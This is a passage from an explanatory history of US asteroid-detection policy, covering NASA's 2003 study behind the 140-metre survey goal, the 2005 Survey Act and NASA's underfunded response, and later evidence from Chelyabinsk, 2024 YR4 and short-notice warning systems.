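The 140 m limit comes from a study that NASA commissioned in August 2002, two months before Weiler told the House subcommittee that it was too early to extend the search. NASA asked twelve specialists what size of object a new search should aim for, how to run it, how long it would take and what it would cost. Grant Stokes, who led the LINEAR search, chaired the team, with Yeomans as vice chair and Harris as a member.

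The team estimated how many people asteroids would harm in an average year, calculated how much of that harm different telescopes could prevent, and compared the benefit with the cost. The 140 m figure came near the end of this calculation.

### How often asteroids hit

For its damage estimates, the team drew one smooth curve through several published counts of near-Earth asteroids. The number larger than a diameter D, in kilometres, was

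N(>D) = 942 × D^(−2.354)

so each halving of the diameter multiplies the number of asteroids by about five. The formula gives 942 asteroids larger than 1 km and about 96,000 larger than 140 m. The team then kept only the potentially hazardous 21 percent, because the others cannot hit Earth until their orbits change, which takes thousands of years. That left about 200 objects larger than 1 km and 20,000 larger than 140 m.

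Harris had calculated the chance that an average object in this hazardous group hits Earth in any one year, and the team's figure was 8.4 in a billion. Multiplying that figure by the number of objects gives the impact rate, which is one impact in about 600,000 years for objects larger than 1 km and one in about 6,000 years for those larger than 140 m.

### Blasts, waves and climate

For impacts on land, the team took the radius of destruction from a 1993 model of asteroid blasts. An asteroid 157 m across would devastate everything within about 40 km, an area roughly one hundred-thousandth of Earth's surface. If the world's 6 billion people were spread evenly over the globe, about 58,000 of them would be inside that circle. Asteroids of about this size (141 to 177 m) hit once in 14,000 years, so on average they would kill about four people a year.

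Asteroids of all sizes together would kill an average of 61 people a year over a very long time, though nearly all years would have no deaths. Using a map of where people live, the team estimated that only about a quarter of these blasts would kill anyone, and that a deadly one would happen about once in 1,500 years.

For impacts at sea, the team used a study by Chesley and Ward, who had calculated how far the waves would run inland and how many people live in the flooded zone. They estimated that the waves would affect an average of 182 people a year, with asteroids 200 to 250 m across contributing the most. The main danger came from waves a few metres high that reach a kilometre or less inland. The team expected most people to escape such waves and perhaps 10 percent to die. It still used the full count, as a stand-in for property damage, because evacuation does not save buildings, but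 added these people to the "casualties" from other causes.

The team had no recent examples of impacts large enough to disrupt the climate worldwide. For its middle estimate, it assumed that an asteroid about 1.6 km across would kill 10 percent of humanity, and it added another ten percentage points each time the asteroid's mass doubled. Ten percent of 6 billion is 600 million people, and an impact of that size happens about once in 3.3 million years, so the average is about 184 deaths a year. The total for all the sizes was 1,011 deaths a year.

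The team then estimated how much danger would remain at the end of 2008, the deadline for the kilometre goal. It simulated five more years of LINEAR's search and left out the danger from asteroids that would be catalogued by then.

| Expected casualties a year | Before any search | Left after 2008 | Range for what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land impacts | 61 | 51 | 28–86 |
| Tsunamis | 182 | 156 | 50–323 |
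| Global effects | 1,011 | 88 | 3–695 |
| Total | 1,254 | 293 | 81–1,105 |

(The totals for what is left are the team's own and differ slightly from the sums of the rows.)

Land impacts account for 17 percent of the 293 casualties, tsunamis for 53 percent and global effects for 30 percent. The team usually rounded the total to 300. By this estimate, the search for kilometre-sized asteroids would have dealt with about three-quarters of the original danger by 2008.

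The figure of 300 includes everyone in the flood zones, whether or not they would die. If a tenth of them died, expected deaths would be about 155 a year. The figure for global effects is probably too high as well, because the simulation ignored every search except LINEAR. The team thought the actual remaining risk from large objects might be two or three times smaller.

### Retired risk

The main benefit that the team credited to a search was retired risk, the danger that drops out of the estimate once astronomers know that an object will miss Earth. Suppose that asteroids at least 1 km across hit Earth once in 500,000 years on average. Astronomers find 90 percent of them, calculate their orbits and establish that none will hit within the next hundred years. An impact during that century can then come only from the 10 percent that nobody has found. If those are as dangerous as the rest,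 the yearly rate of impacts without warning is

1/500,000 × 0.10 = 1/5,000,000

or one in 5 million years. The chance of such an impact during the century falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000. The difference is the retired risk.

The asteroids are on the same orbits as before, and only astronomers' knowledge of them has changed. If astronomers had found one on course for Earth, the estimated risk would have jumped. The search would then have helped only if people used the warning to deflect the asteroid or to get out of its way.

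Surveys also retire risk only temporarily, because orbits shift slowly and some asteroids that are safe today will hit Earth over hundreds of thousands of years. Astronomers therefore have to keep extending their predictions.

The team distinguished this benefit from that of a late warning, when a telescope spots an unknown asteroid days or months before it hits. People would have time to leave the area but not to deflect the asteroid, so the team treated late warnings as saving lives but not buildings. Late warnings also stop when the telescope shuts down, whereas the team counted the catalogue's benefits for up to 100 years after a survey ended.

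### The telescopes and their cost

The team compared ground telescopes with mirrors of 1 to 8 m and space telescopes with mirrors of 0.5 to 2 m, alone and in combination. It adapted Defense Department software to simulate a population of asteroids orbiting the Sun and record which ones each telescope would detect. The simulation accounted for bad weather, moonlight and the faint glow of dust in the solar system. The team checked the results against LINEAR's real detections.

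The options that could reach the team's goal within 20 years cost between $236 million and $397 million, and the fastest needed about seven years. Finishing in less than ten years required a space telescope with a 1 or 2 m mirror in an orbit similar to Venus's. Three 4 m ground telescopes would take about 15 years. The team simulated only visible-light telescopes. It recognized that an infrared space telescope of the same size might be more sensitive, but the detectors and coolers were not ready for a project starting in 2005.

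To price the benefits, the team valued a life at $1.6 million, scaled down from an American figure in proportion to world income, and added $98,000 per person for economic damage. On its middle estimate of the danger, the benefits of every option covered its cost within a year.

The published benefits are so large that the team must have counted everyone in the tsunami flood zones as killed, although it expected nine in ten of them to survive. Correcting this would cut the total benefit roughly in half. The search would still be a good investment, since the team estimated that a 1 m telescope near Venus would bring benefits worth 13 times its $328 million cost over ten years.

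Comparing costs and benefits did not settle how far the search should go, so the team had to choose its goal on other grounds. A single 1 m telescope in Hawaii would return 131 times its $32 million cost in ten years, far more per dollar than any space telescope, but it could not reach the team's goal within 20 years.

### From 90 percent of the risk to 140 metres

The team first judged it realistic to remove 90 percent of the risk from asteroids smaller than 1 km. It did not derive this figure, which is the same percentage as in the kilometre goal. It then calculated how much of this risk a survey would remove by finding 90 percent of the potentially hazardous objects above various sizes. The existing searches would remove 17 percent of the risk by the end of 2008, and a survey that found 90 percent of the objects larger than 140 m would remove 90 percent.

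The two percentages match because a survey that finds 90 percent of the asteroids larger than 140 m removes more than 90 percent of the risk from them, and some of the risk from smaller ones. The larger asteroids it misses are mostly close to the 140 m limit, and it finds nearly all of the bigger, more dangerous ones. Asteroids smaller than 140 m account for about a fifth of the risk from blasts and tsunamis in the team's tables, and the survey finds many of these too, including about half of those around 50 m.

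The target is probably 140 m rather than a round number because of how the team grouped asteroids by size. Each group covered a doubling in mass, which put the boundaries in this range at 112, 141 and 177 m. With different groups, the team might have recommended 130 or 150 m. Uncertainty about the total danger mattered less, because each size's share of it was nearly the same in the low, middle and high estimates.

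A survey that met the goal would reduce expected casualties from about 300 a year to fewer than 30 and find nearly all of the remaining kilometre-sized asteroids. The team left out comets on very long orbits, which add only about 1 percent to the risk.

The team's first recommendation was that future goals should be "stated explicitly in terms of the statistical risk eliminated". Its second was a goal of eliminating 90 percent of the risk from sub-kilometre objects, with no mention of a diameter. The team gave the 140 m figure in answer to NASA's question about the smallest objects to search for. It also asked NASA to invite competing proposals for the telescopes. According to SpaceDaily's *NASA Releases NearEarth Object Search Report*, NASA considered the findings preliminary and thought the programme needed a much more detailed definition.

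When Congress adopted the target in 2005, it wrote a diameter and a percentage into the law and applied them to all near-Earth objects, although the team had meant only the potentially hazardous fifth. A count is easier to check than an amount of risk, which depends on models of blasts, waves and climate whose estimates ranged from 81 to 1,105 casualties a year. But in a count, an asteroid 150 m across counts the same as one 900 m across, which would hit with about 200 times the energy.

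### What later estimates changed

In 2010 the National Research Council estimated that asteroids would cause an average of 91 deaths a year. NASA later asked a new team, again led by Stokes, to answer the same seven questions as in 2003. In *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017) estimated that asteroids still undiscovered in 2023 would cause about 180 casualties a year. Their figure for all hazardous asteroids, including those already found, was about 2,500, so discoveries by 2023 would have removed about 93 percent of the estimated risk.

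| | 2003 study | 2017 study |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Earth objects larger than 140 m | About 96,000 | About 25,000 |
| Casualties a year before the new survey | About 300 | About 180 |
| Casualties a year after it | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 80 |
| Largest part of the remaining risk | Tsunamis, 53% | Global effects, about 95% |
| Cost of the survey | $236–397 million | $750 million–$2 billion |
| Duration | 7–20 years | 9–25 years |

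The 2003 curve assumed that the number of asteroids rises at a constant rate as size decreases. Later surveys showed that it rises more slowly between 1 km and 140 m. With the 2017 team's figures, an asteroid of at least 140 m hits Earth about once in 24,000 years, compared with once in 6,000 in the 2003 study. Newer estimates are also longer than the 2003 figure, and the shortest, from Nugent and colleagues in 2025, is 11,000 years.

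The 2017 team estimated that about 40 people a year would be in areas flooded by asteroid tsunamis, compared with 182 in the 2003 study, and expected only about three casualties among them. Some of this drop must come from the lower number of asteroids. Researchers had also found that an asteroid exploding in the air passes very little energy to the water, and that even one that reaches the surface turns only about 1 percent of its remaining energy into a wave. The 2017 team assumed 1.5 percent to be cautious. Even the new figures are probably too high, because the model left out the protection that harbours and continental shelves give.

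The team also rebuilt the blast model, for which it had assumed a single speed and one type of hard rock in 2003. For the update, it simulated nearly 60 million impacts with different speeds, angles, densities and strengths, and followed each asteroid as it broke up in the atmosphere. The team used computer simulations for the largest explosions because formulas based on nuclear tests do not work well at that size, where the hot gas rises and changes the shock wave on the ground. Land impacts made up only about 5 percent of the remaining risk in the new estimate.

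Almost all the rest came from global effects. In the 2003 middle estimate, these began with asteroids about 1.4 km across. Once the team allowed for unusually fast and dense asteroids, half of those 1 km across had global effects, and so did some smaller ones. This raised the expected casualties after a new survey from fewer than 30 to fewer than 80. However, Stokes and colleagues reused the 2003 report's figure for the share of humanity that would die, which was little more than an informed guess. The update therefore did least to improve the estimate of the largest part of the remaining risk.

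The higher cost reflects inflation and more cautious accounting at NASA. The 2017 team also concluded that the survey needed a space telescope, though ground telescopes alone had seemed sufficient in 2003. Infrared detectors had matured by 2017, and the team could include them in its simulations. Infrared or visible-light telescopes with mirrors of 0.5 to 1 m, placed at a point between Earth and the Sun, offered the best value.

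The 140 m target stayed the same despite all of these changes. The 2017 team again found that cataloguing 90 percent of the asteroids above that size would cover 90 percent of the risk from impacts without global effects, and that the benefits would exceed the costs. Stokes said the bottom line "remains the same as it did in 2003", according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *New report assesses status of detecting near-Earth asteroids*. His team also said again that goals are best stated in terms of risk, although it now preferred to call that risk "characterized" rather than "eliminated".

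Under the new estimates, the share of asteroids found became an even weaker measure of the remaining risk. More than half of the asteroids covered by the 140-metre mandate are smaller than 250 m, so they largely determine the published completeness. Most of the remaining risk comes from undiscovered asteroids larger than about 600 m, and the 2017 team's tables imply that only about 300 of those were still undiscovered in early 2016.

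## A legal mandate without money, 2005 to 2010

President George W. Bush signed the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act on 30 December 2005, as one section of a NASA authorization law. Congress named it after the committee chairman who had pressed NASA to study asteroids in the early 1990s. The Act made the 2003 team's 140 m figure a legal requirement.

### What the Act requires

The U.S. Code's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey* requires NASA's administrator to plan, develop and implement a survey of near-Earth objects at least 140 m across. NASA must detect the objects, track them to determine their orbits, catalogue them, and characterize them by measuring physical properties such as size and composition.

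A separate sentence sets the 90 percent figure, making it "the goal of the Survey program" to complete that share of the catalogue within 15 years, or by the end of 2020. NASA therefore has a firm duty to run a survey, but the percentage and the date are only an aim. If NASA tried and fell short, it would probably not have broken the law.

The number of asteroids NASA must find changes when astronomers revise their population estimates, because Congress required the agency to measure completeness against "statistically predicted populations". In 2007 NASA put the population at about 100,000, so the 90 percent target would have required 90,000 discoveries. With the 2017 estimate of about 25,000, it requires 22,500.

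The Act also required two reports from NASA. In the first, due within a year, NASA had to analyse ways of doing the survey, recommend one with a proposed budget, and analyse ways to divert an asteroid on course for Earth. In the second, due in the fifth year, it had to summarize what it had done and spent. The Act specified no funding for the survey, no targets before 2020 and no penalty for missing the goal.

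### NASA's reply in March 2007

NASA sent Congress its first report in March 2007, more than two months late. Most of the report's options relied on two projects that other agencies might pay for. Pan-STARRS was to have four 1.8 m telescopes in Hawaii, with money from the Air Force. The Large Synoptic Survey Telescope (LSST), later renamed the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, would have an 8.4 m mirror. If NASA shared both, it would come close to its goal of 90 percent by 2020, but to meet the goal it would also need a telescope of its own.

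| Option | Found by end of 2020 | Year of reaching 90% | Cost to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing searches only | 14% | Decades after 2030 | Not given |
| Shared Pan-STARRS and LSST | 83% | 2026 | $469 million |
| A second LSST for NASA alone | 85% | 2024 | $870 million |
| Infrared telescope in an orbit like Venus's | 89% | 2021 | $860 million |
| Shared telescopes plus a second LSST | 90% | 2020 | $836 million |
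| Shared telescopes plus the infrared telescope | 97% | 2017 | $1,006 million |

The costs are in 2006 dollars. The figures for the two options without shared telescopes come from a longer study that NASA did not release at the time.

All the percentages cover potentially hazardous objects only. NASA asked Congress to narrow the goal in the same way, which would have cut the population it covered from about 100,000 objects to about 20,000. NASA argued that the other objects posed no threat and that the smaller number was more realistic. The 2003 team had recommended the same change. When a congressman asked the scientists about the idea at a hearing that November, none of them objected, but Congress kept the wider definition.

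NASA recommended none of the new options. It proposed to continue the existing search and seek opportunities to share other agencies' telescopes, because "due to current budget constraints, NASA cannot initiate a new program at this time." The Associated Press' *NASA Can't Afford Hunt for Killer Asteroids* quoted Simon Worden, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center, as saying, "We know what to do, we just don't have the money."

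The existing programme cost $4.1 million a year. About $3 million of this went to the search teams and their telescopes, $500,000 to JPL and $400,000 to the Minor Planet Center, according to the House Subcommittee on Space and Aeronautics' *Hearing Charter* (2007). The cheapest option that met the deadline would have cost a little over $60 million a year from late 2007 to 2020, or about 15 times as much.

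### The withheld study and its critics

The longer study, NASA's *2006 Near-Earth Object Survey and Deflection Study* (2006), ran to 272 pages and gave costs for many more options than the report to Congress did. NASA printed about 100 copies and refused requests from the public, according to Secrecy News' *NASA Tries, Fails to Withhold Planetary Defense Report*. A NASA contractor said the copies were a "thank you" to the people who had worked on the study.

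The B612 Foundation, a private group that promotes ways of deflecting asteroids, obtained a copy of the study and posted it online in the spring of 2007. NASA then released a note describing the study as an incomplete draft, although it was labeled a final report on the cover. Staff had stopped work on it in October 2006, when NASA decided to write a shorter report. NASA also warned in the note that the cost estimates were suitable for comparing options but not for budgeting.

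Russell Schweickart, a former Apollo astronaut who chaired the B612 Foundation, and Clark Chapman each reviewed the study and sent NASA their criticisms. The foundation's *B612 Response to NASA’s 2007 NEO Report to Congress Stirs Controversy* (2007) lists three complaints: NASA had refused to recommend a programme, withheld the analysis behind its report, and made technical errors about deflection.

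The law supports the critics' first complaint. Schweickart (2007), in *Testimony of Russell Schweickart, Hearing on Near-Earth Objects*, told Congress he could sympathize with NASA's fear of an unfunded mandate. But Congress had asked for a proposed budget precisely because NASA was short of money, so the shortage did not excuse leaving the budget out.

He also reported that experts from both telescope projects thought NASA's costs were too high. Anthony Tyson, the physicist who directed the LSST project, said that building the telescope would cost $389 million and running it for 12 years $444 million. The asteroid survey would account for about 15 percent of the total, or $125 million, and would find 90 percent of the hazardous objects by 2026. NASA's estimate of $469 million covered more, including Pan-STARRS and data management, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, Tyson's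 option would have cost about $10 million a year. NASA could have recommended it as a modest increase, although the National Science Foundation had not yet agreed to build the telescope.

The dispute over deflection was mostly about which asteroids to plan for. NASA had found nuclear explosions 10 to 100 times more effective than the alternatives. Schweickart objected that even the easiest of NASA's test cases belonged to a group that made up only 2 percent of likely impacts, and that non-nuclear methods could deflect more than 99 percent of likely threats. NASA replied in a note that its cases were meant to cover the range of possible threats, not to show how common each one was. That is a fair defence of the calculations, but it does not answer Schweickart's point about the likeliest threats.

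### The hearing of November 2007

The House space subcommittee questioned NASA about the report on 8 November 2007. Scott Pace, who ran the office behind the study, confirmed that the existing programme would find only 14 percent of the hazardous objects by 2020. He said NASA would be "pleased to implement a more aggressive NEO program" if the President and Congress directed it to (Pace 2007, *Testimony of Scott Pace, Hearing on Near-Earth Objects*). Congress had already passed the Act, and the President had signed it. Pace's real condition was money, since he also said that NASA could not put a new asteroid programme ahead of its existing science and exploration missions.

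Rohrabacher later asked in writing how NASA justified refusing to recommend a programme. Pace answered that its recommendation was "commensurate with the resources the Agency has been appropriated", according to the hearing record, the House Subcommittee on Space and Aeronautics' *Near-Earth Objects (NEOs)* (2008).

The 14 percent forecast was uncertain because estimates of the total number of hazardous objects varied widely. Yeomans told the subcommittee that astronomers had found less than 4 percent of about 20,000. Tyson, in his written answers, put the known objects at about 600 and the total at 4,000. By his figures, astronomers had already found 15 percent, more than NASA expected by 2020. Tyson's total was much closer to later estimates.

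Members also worried about the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, which the National Science Foundation planned to close after 2011 unless partners helped pay for it. Its radar could quickly determine whether a newly found asteroid would hit Earth. But radar cannot search for unknown asteroids, so it did not add to the count the Act required. Schweickart warned that a programme limited to discovery could end up chasing "an abstract quota", because NASA had assigned nobody to think about deflection.

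### Whether a delay adds much risk

Pace argued that a delay of 5 to 10 years would carry "little additional risk", because asteroids of about 140 m hit Earth only once every 5,000 years or so. If impacts come at random, once every T years on average, the chance of at least one in t years is

P = 1 − e^(−t/T) ≈ t/T

With T = 5,000 years, this gives 0.1 percent for five years and 0.2 percent for ten. A completed survey would still miss a tenth of the objects, so a ten-year delay would add about 0.18 percent, or 1 in 550. With the 2017 team's interval of 24,000 years, it would add about 1 in 2,700. Yeomans estimated that a deflection mission would take 10 to 20 years to prepare, which would postpone the unprotected decade but not lengthen it.

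A large impact is unlikely, but it could cause so many casualties that Tyson estimated the survey would prevent an average of about 90 a year. A ten-year delay would therefore mean about 900 expected casualties, or a loss of $1.4 billion at the $1.6 million per life that the 2003 team used. That is more than any option in NASA's table would cost.

This calculation assumes, however, that a survey gives no protection until it is finished, when in fact each discovery helps. The shared telescopes would have found 83 percent of the hazardous objects by 2020, and adding a second LSST would have raised this to 90 percent. If finding 90 percent prevents 90 casualties a year, each percentage point prevents roughly one. The second telescope would therefore have cost an extra $366 million to prevent at most seven casualties a year between 2020 and 2026, or about 40 in all, a benefit worth less than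 $70 million.

Pace was therefore right that finishing in 2020 was not worth a lot of extra money. Yeomans and Tyson, who both wanted the survey, agreed. Yeomans said the date had served as "some sort of a metric to judge progress by" and that a slip of 5 to 10 years was acceptable. Tyson thought keeping the 90 percent goal mattered more than meeting the deadline, and that saving a few years did not justify the cost of a space telescope.

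But NASA had no funded plan even to start. It expected the existing searches alone to find 14 percent by 2020, 69 percentage points less than with the shared telescopes. By the same rough measure, that gap amounts to about 69 casualties a year, valued at $110 million. At that rate, the benefit of closing it would cover the whole $469 million in a little over four years. Yeomans calculated that the existing searches would need more than a century to reach 90 percent. Pace's own figure of one impact every 5,000 years implies about a 2 percent chance of an impact in a century.

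Pace did expect some help from Pan-STARRS. NASA had given the project's team $450,000 in 2007 to adapt its software, and he said the full system could find more than 70 percent of the hazardous objects by 2020. That depended on the Air Force paying for all four telescopes, so NASA had little control over the length of the delay.

More money later could not easily make up for a late start. Many asteroids take several years to orbit the Sun and spend much of that time too far away to see. Tyson explained that even a very capable survey therefore has a natural time scale, τ, of a few years. In the exponential model that Harris used for the kilometre goal, finding 90 percent takes

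t = τ × ln(10) ≈ 2.3τ

or about a decade if τ is a little over four years. NASA's completion dates assumed that it would begin acquiring new systems on 1 October 2007, which had already passed by the day of the hearing. Morrison (2007), in *NEO News (11/12/07) More on Congress NEO Hearings*, wrote that he cared more about when the new survey started than when it ended. Estimates of both the population and the telescopes' performance could be wrong by a factor of two, so nobody would know the completion date until the survey was well under way.

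The 5,000-year interval also leaves out smaller asteroids, which the survey would also find. Yeomans estimated that objects of at least 50 m hit Earth about once every 700 years, which implies a 1.4 percent chance of an impact in ten years. NASA expected the shared telescopes to find about 42 percent of these objects by 2020. The chance that a ten-year delay would leave a preventable impact undetected is therefore about 0.6 percent, three times Pace's figure, though many of those impacts would do little damage.

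The risk in the next few years is always small, so an agency that accepts Pace's argument for waiting could wait indefinitely.

### Why the duty was cheap to pass and cheap to miss

Members of Congress could vote to require the survey without cutting another programme or raising NASA's budget, because the House science committee writes authorization laws and different committees decide how much money NASA receives. They could also take credit for protecting the public.

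The required budget proposal could have forced that choice by giving the appropriations committees a specific plan to accept or reject. But NASA had a strong reason not to submit one. If it proposed a programme and Congress told it to go ahead without extra money, NASA would have to pay for it out of other missions' budgets. Schweickart described a widespread belief in NASA and among space scientists that each dollar for asteroids was a dollar taken from science or exploration. He wanted Congress to fund the search separately, as a public safety programme.

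The Act set no penalty for missing the goal, and cutting NASA's budget, Congress's usual way of disciplining an agency, would have slowed the search further. The subcommittee could hold hearings and ask for the missing plan, and it did both. In the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Subcommittee Questions NASA’s Plan for Detecting Hazardous Asteroids* (2007), Udall promised to monitor NASA's work until the plan was complete, but he did not offer any money. Schweickart's first recommendation was that Congress direct NASA again, in clearer language, to obey the law it had already passed.

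In 2010, nearly a third of the way through the 15 years, the National Research Council found that the survey still lacked the funding it needed. NASA's budget for asteroid searches did begin to grow soon afterwards.

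## Chelyabinsk and the objects below the size limits

On the morning of 15 February 2013, an asteroid about 19 m across exploded in the air near Chelyabinsk, Russia. The smaller size limit in the two national goals is about seven times that width, so finding this asteroid in advance would not have counted toward either goal.

In *A 500-kiloton airburst over Chelyabinsk and an enhanced hazard from small impactors*, Brown, Assink and colleagues reconstructed the event from satellite sensors, seismic stations, low-frequency sound detectors and more than 400 video cameras. They estimated the asteroid's diameter at 17 to 20 m and its energy at 400 to 600 kilotons of TNT. It came in at only 17 degrees above the horizontal and released most of its energy high in the atmosphere, peaking near 29.5 km. To someone directly below, it would have looked 30 times brighter than the Sun. Chow and Brown (2025)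 report in *Decameter-sized Earth impactors -- I* that the shock wave broke thousands of windows and injured 1,600 people. More than a million people live in the affected area.

No survey detected the Chelyabinsk asteroid before impact because it approached from the direction of the Sun. *The orbit of the Chelyabinsk event impactor* (2013), which calculated the orbit from public video footage, estimates that the asteroid became bright enough for surveys only in the last few hours. By then it was probably within 15 degrees of the Sun, where ground-based telescopes cannot search. The asteroid was also small, about 19 m across, and an object that size reflects about one-fiftieth as much light as a 140 m asteroid with the same surface at the same distance.

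### How often such asteroids hit

Brown and his co-authors also asked whether Chelyabinsk was a rare piece of bad luck. They collected every known airburst of at least one kiloton between 1994 and mid-2013, 58 in all, from US government satellites and sound detectors. They then fitted a curve for the number of impacts per year with an energy of at least E kilotons:

N = 3.31 × E^(−0.68)

For E = 500 this gives 0.048 a year, or one Chelyabinsk-sized impact every 21 years. Telescope counts implied only a 13 percent chance of such an impact in any 20-year period, or about one every 140 years. For objects 15 to 30 m across, Brown and colleagues found an impact rate about ten times higher than the telescope surveys suggested.

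They warned that the excess at large sizes came from single events. Leaving out the biggest airbursts barely changed the slope of their curve, but the curve then rested on much smaller asteroids. They also pointed to two earlier explosions that were unlikely given the telescope counts: the 1908 Tunguska explosion, which flattened Siberian forest, and a probable 1.5-megaton airburst in 1963, which no other record confirms.

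Later research has concentrated on asteroids about 10 m across, which hit Earth often enough for the impacts to be counted. In 2022 the US Space Force released decades of classified satellite data, and Chow and Brown used them to identify 14 impacts by objects larger than 7.5 m in 30 years. That is about one every two years, compared with one every 20 to 40 years estimated from telescope surveys. One proposed explanation is that a larger asteroid broke up while passing close to a planet and left fragments on orbits that often cross Earth's path. Chow and Brown found no two orbits similar enough to suggest a recent break-up, but 14 objects are too few to rule one out.

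The size of the gap depends on the minimum object size counted. Chow and Brown estimate that only two of the 14 objects were larger than 10 m and that a third was just under, which makes one impact every 10 to 15 years. For objects of that size, *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a population model based on telescope surveys, gives one impact about every 40 years, and an earlier version, *NEOMOD 2* (2023), gave one every 17. The difference is then a factor of four or less. The follow-up study *Decameter-sized Earth Impactors -- II* (2026) also drops one of the 14 because its recorded energy was probably too high.

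The newest test leaves the question open. Cheng and Scolnic (2026), in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II*, compared four records of impacts on Earth with a simulation of known types of asteroid orbit. The observed rates were 2.2 to 21 times higher than the simulated one. Comets that Jupiter has pulled into short orbits might account for part of the difference. But their contribution in the simulation, described in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. I* (2026), is based on a single impact, scaled up to about five.

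Small asteroids therefore probably hit more often than telescope counts imply, by a factor that nobody has determined or explained. There is very little evidence for this above 20 m, so applying the tenfold figure to everything below 140 m would be a mistake.

### What the limit leaves out

Asteroids between 20 and 140 m are far more numerous than those the 140-metre mandate covers, and one of them is much more likely to hit Earth in any given century. Astronomers have found about 10 percent of those between 45 and 140 m. In 2013 they knew of about 500 of the estimated 20 million asteroids between 10 and 20 m across.

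Surveys also catalogue asteroids below the limit, because their telescopes record anything bright enough to detect. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2025) reports that astronomers had found more than 38,000 near-Earth objects by April 2025, about 70 percent of them smaller than 140 m. The limit affects how NASA designs new telescopes, which objects it follows up, and how much progress it reports to Congress.

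A dangerous asteroid can go undetected until it is close to Earth. A small observatory in Brazil discovered asteroid 2019 OK on 24 July 2019, about a day before it passed 65,000 km above Earth's surface, a fifth of the distance to the Moon. Radar observations put its diameter at 70 to 130 m (Zambrano-Marin, 2022, *Radar and Optical Characterization of Near-Earth Asteroid 2019 OK*). If it had exploded over land, it could have devastated an area about 80 km across, according to NASA's *Largest Asteroid To Pass This Close To Earth in a Century*. Asteroids of this size hit Earth only once in several thousand years.

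The Pan-STARRS survey had already photographed the asteroid twice. Wainscoat and Weryk report in *Insights into the appearance of close approaching and impacting asteroids from Pan-STARRS* that on 28 June it was too faint for the software to detect. By 7 July it was four times brighter, but it was moving only 0.01 degrees a day against the stars, too slowly for the software to recognize it as an asteroid. Around 17 July the full Moon passed in front of it. The software was worst at detecting asteroids heading almost straight for Earth, because they tend to look stationary.

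Asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 m across, had a better outcome. A telescope in Chile found it on 27 December 2024, and within hours JPL and ESA had identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032. By the end of January the probability of impact had passed 1 percent, which put the asteroid at level 3 on the Torino scale. The scale rates possible impacts from 0 to 10 by probability and size, and no asteroid had rated above 2 since Apophis in 2004. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which coordinates observatories, issued its first official impact notice on 29 January 2025. The probability peaked at 3.1 percent, or 1 in 32, according to *2024 YR4* (2026).

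*Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how astronomers tracked the asteroid as it faded. Bright moonlight stopped observations for about a week in mid-February, and afterwards only large telescopes could still see the asteroid. The measurements ruled out the Earth impact by the end of the month. A 4 percent chance of hitting the Moon remained, and astronomers expected to wait until 2028 for another look. But the James Webb Space Telescope photographed the asteroid in February 2026, at about one twenty-fifth of the brightness that ground-based telescopes can detect. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new orbit misses the Moon's centre by about 22,900 km and rules out any Earth impact for the next hundred years.

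This was the most serious impact alert in 20 years, and astronomers resolved it almost eight years before the possible impact date. It did not bring NASA closer to meeting the 140-metre mandate.

### Lowering the limit

In March 2017 Congress amended the Survey Act and asked NASA to assess what it would need to speed up the existing survey and to extend its programme to potentially hazardous objects smaller than 140 m. The text in the US Code's *Near-Earth Objects* (2018) gave NASA 270 days, until mid-December 2017. Congress kept the 140 m goal and did not set a new size, percentage or deadline for the survey.

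A lower size limit would make the task much larger. By the formula the 2003 team used, there are about 11 times as many asteroids above 50 m as above 140 m. If that ratio holds for the newer estimate of 25,000 objects above 140 m, finding 90 percent of those above 50 m would take roughly 250,000 discoveries instead of 22,500. *Predictions of Imminent Earth Impactors Discovered by LSST* (Chow, Jurić and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecast that the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should raise the number of known near-Earth objects of every size to about 127,000, which is only about half that many.

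Each asteroid would also be harder to find. A 50 m asteroid reflects about an eighth as much light as a 140 m one, so a telescope needs a mirror nearly three times as wide to see it at the same distance. Even the existing goal requires an infrared space telescope, NEO Surveyor, which NASA expects to cost $1.6 billion and to need 10 to 12 years of observations. A 50 m survey would cost more or take longer, and it would probably do both.

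Small asteroids are also hard to follow up, because they are usually bright enough to see only when they are close, and they fade within weeks. De Wit and colleagues expect new surveys to find many of them faster than other telescopes can measure their orbits, and Webb cannot track them all. If the size limit were lowered without adding follow-up telescopes, the catalogue would gain thousands of objects whose future positions nobody could predict.

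### Short-notice warning

The alternative is to accept that most small asteroids will stay undiscovered and to watch for the ones about to hit. The astronomer John Tonry described a system for this, the Asteroid Terrestrial-impact Last Alert System (ATLAS), in *An Early Warning System for Asteroid Impact* (2010). NASA began funding it in 2013. The University of Hawaiʻi, which runs ATLAS, received a $5 million grant to develop it, about 0.3 percent of NEO Surveyor's expected cost. ATLAS has 50 cm telescopes in Hawaii, Chile and South Africa, with a further unit on Tenerife, and scans the visible sky every night. One of its telescopes discovered 2024 YR4.

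Tonry expected about a week's notice for a 50 m asteroid and three weeks for a 140 m one. In *Linking Sky-plane Observations of Moving Objects*, Tonry (2023) gives a figure of about three days for a 30 m asteroid, and he considers several days the minimum for civil defence. For an object the size of Chelyabinsk's, the aim is only tens of hours, according to *Monitoring near-Earth-object discoveries for imminent impactors* (2018). That would be enough time to tell people to stay away from windows.

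As first designed, with telescopes only in the northern hemisphere, ATLAS would have caught a little more than half of incoming asteroids above 50 m and almost two-thirds of 140 m asteroids. The southern telescopes improve on this, but ATLAS still cannot see asteroids coming from the direction of the Sun, so it would have missed the Chelyabinsk asteroid. It also missed 2019 OK, although ESA's *Asteroid's surprise close approach illustrates need for more eyes on the sky* reports that astronomers later found the asteroid in ATLAS's archived images.

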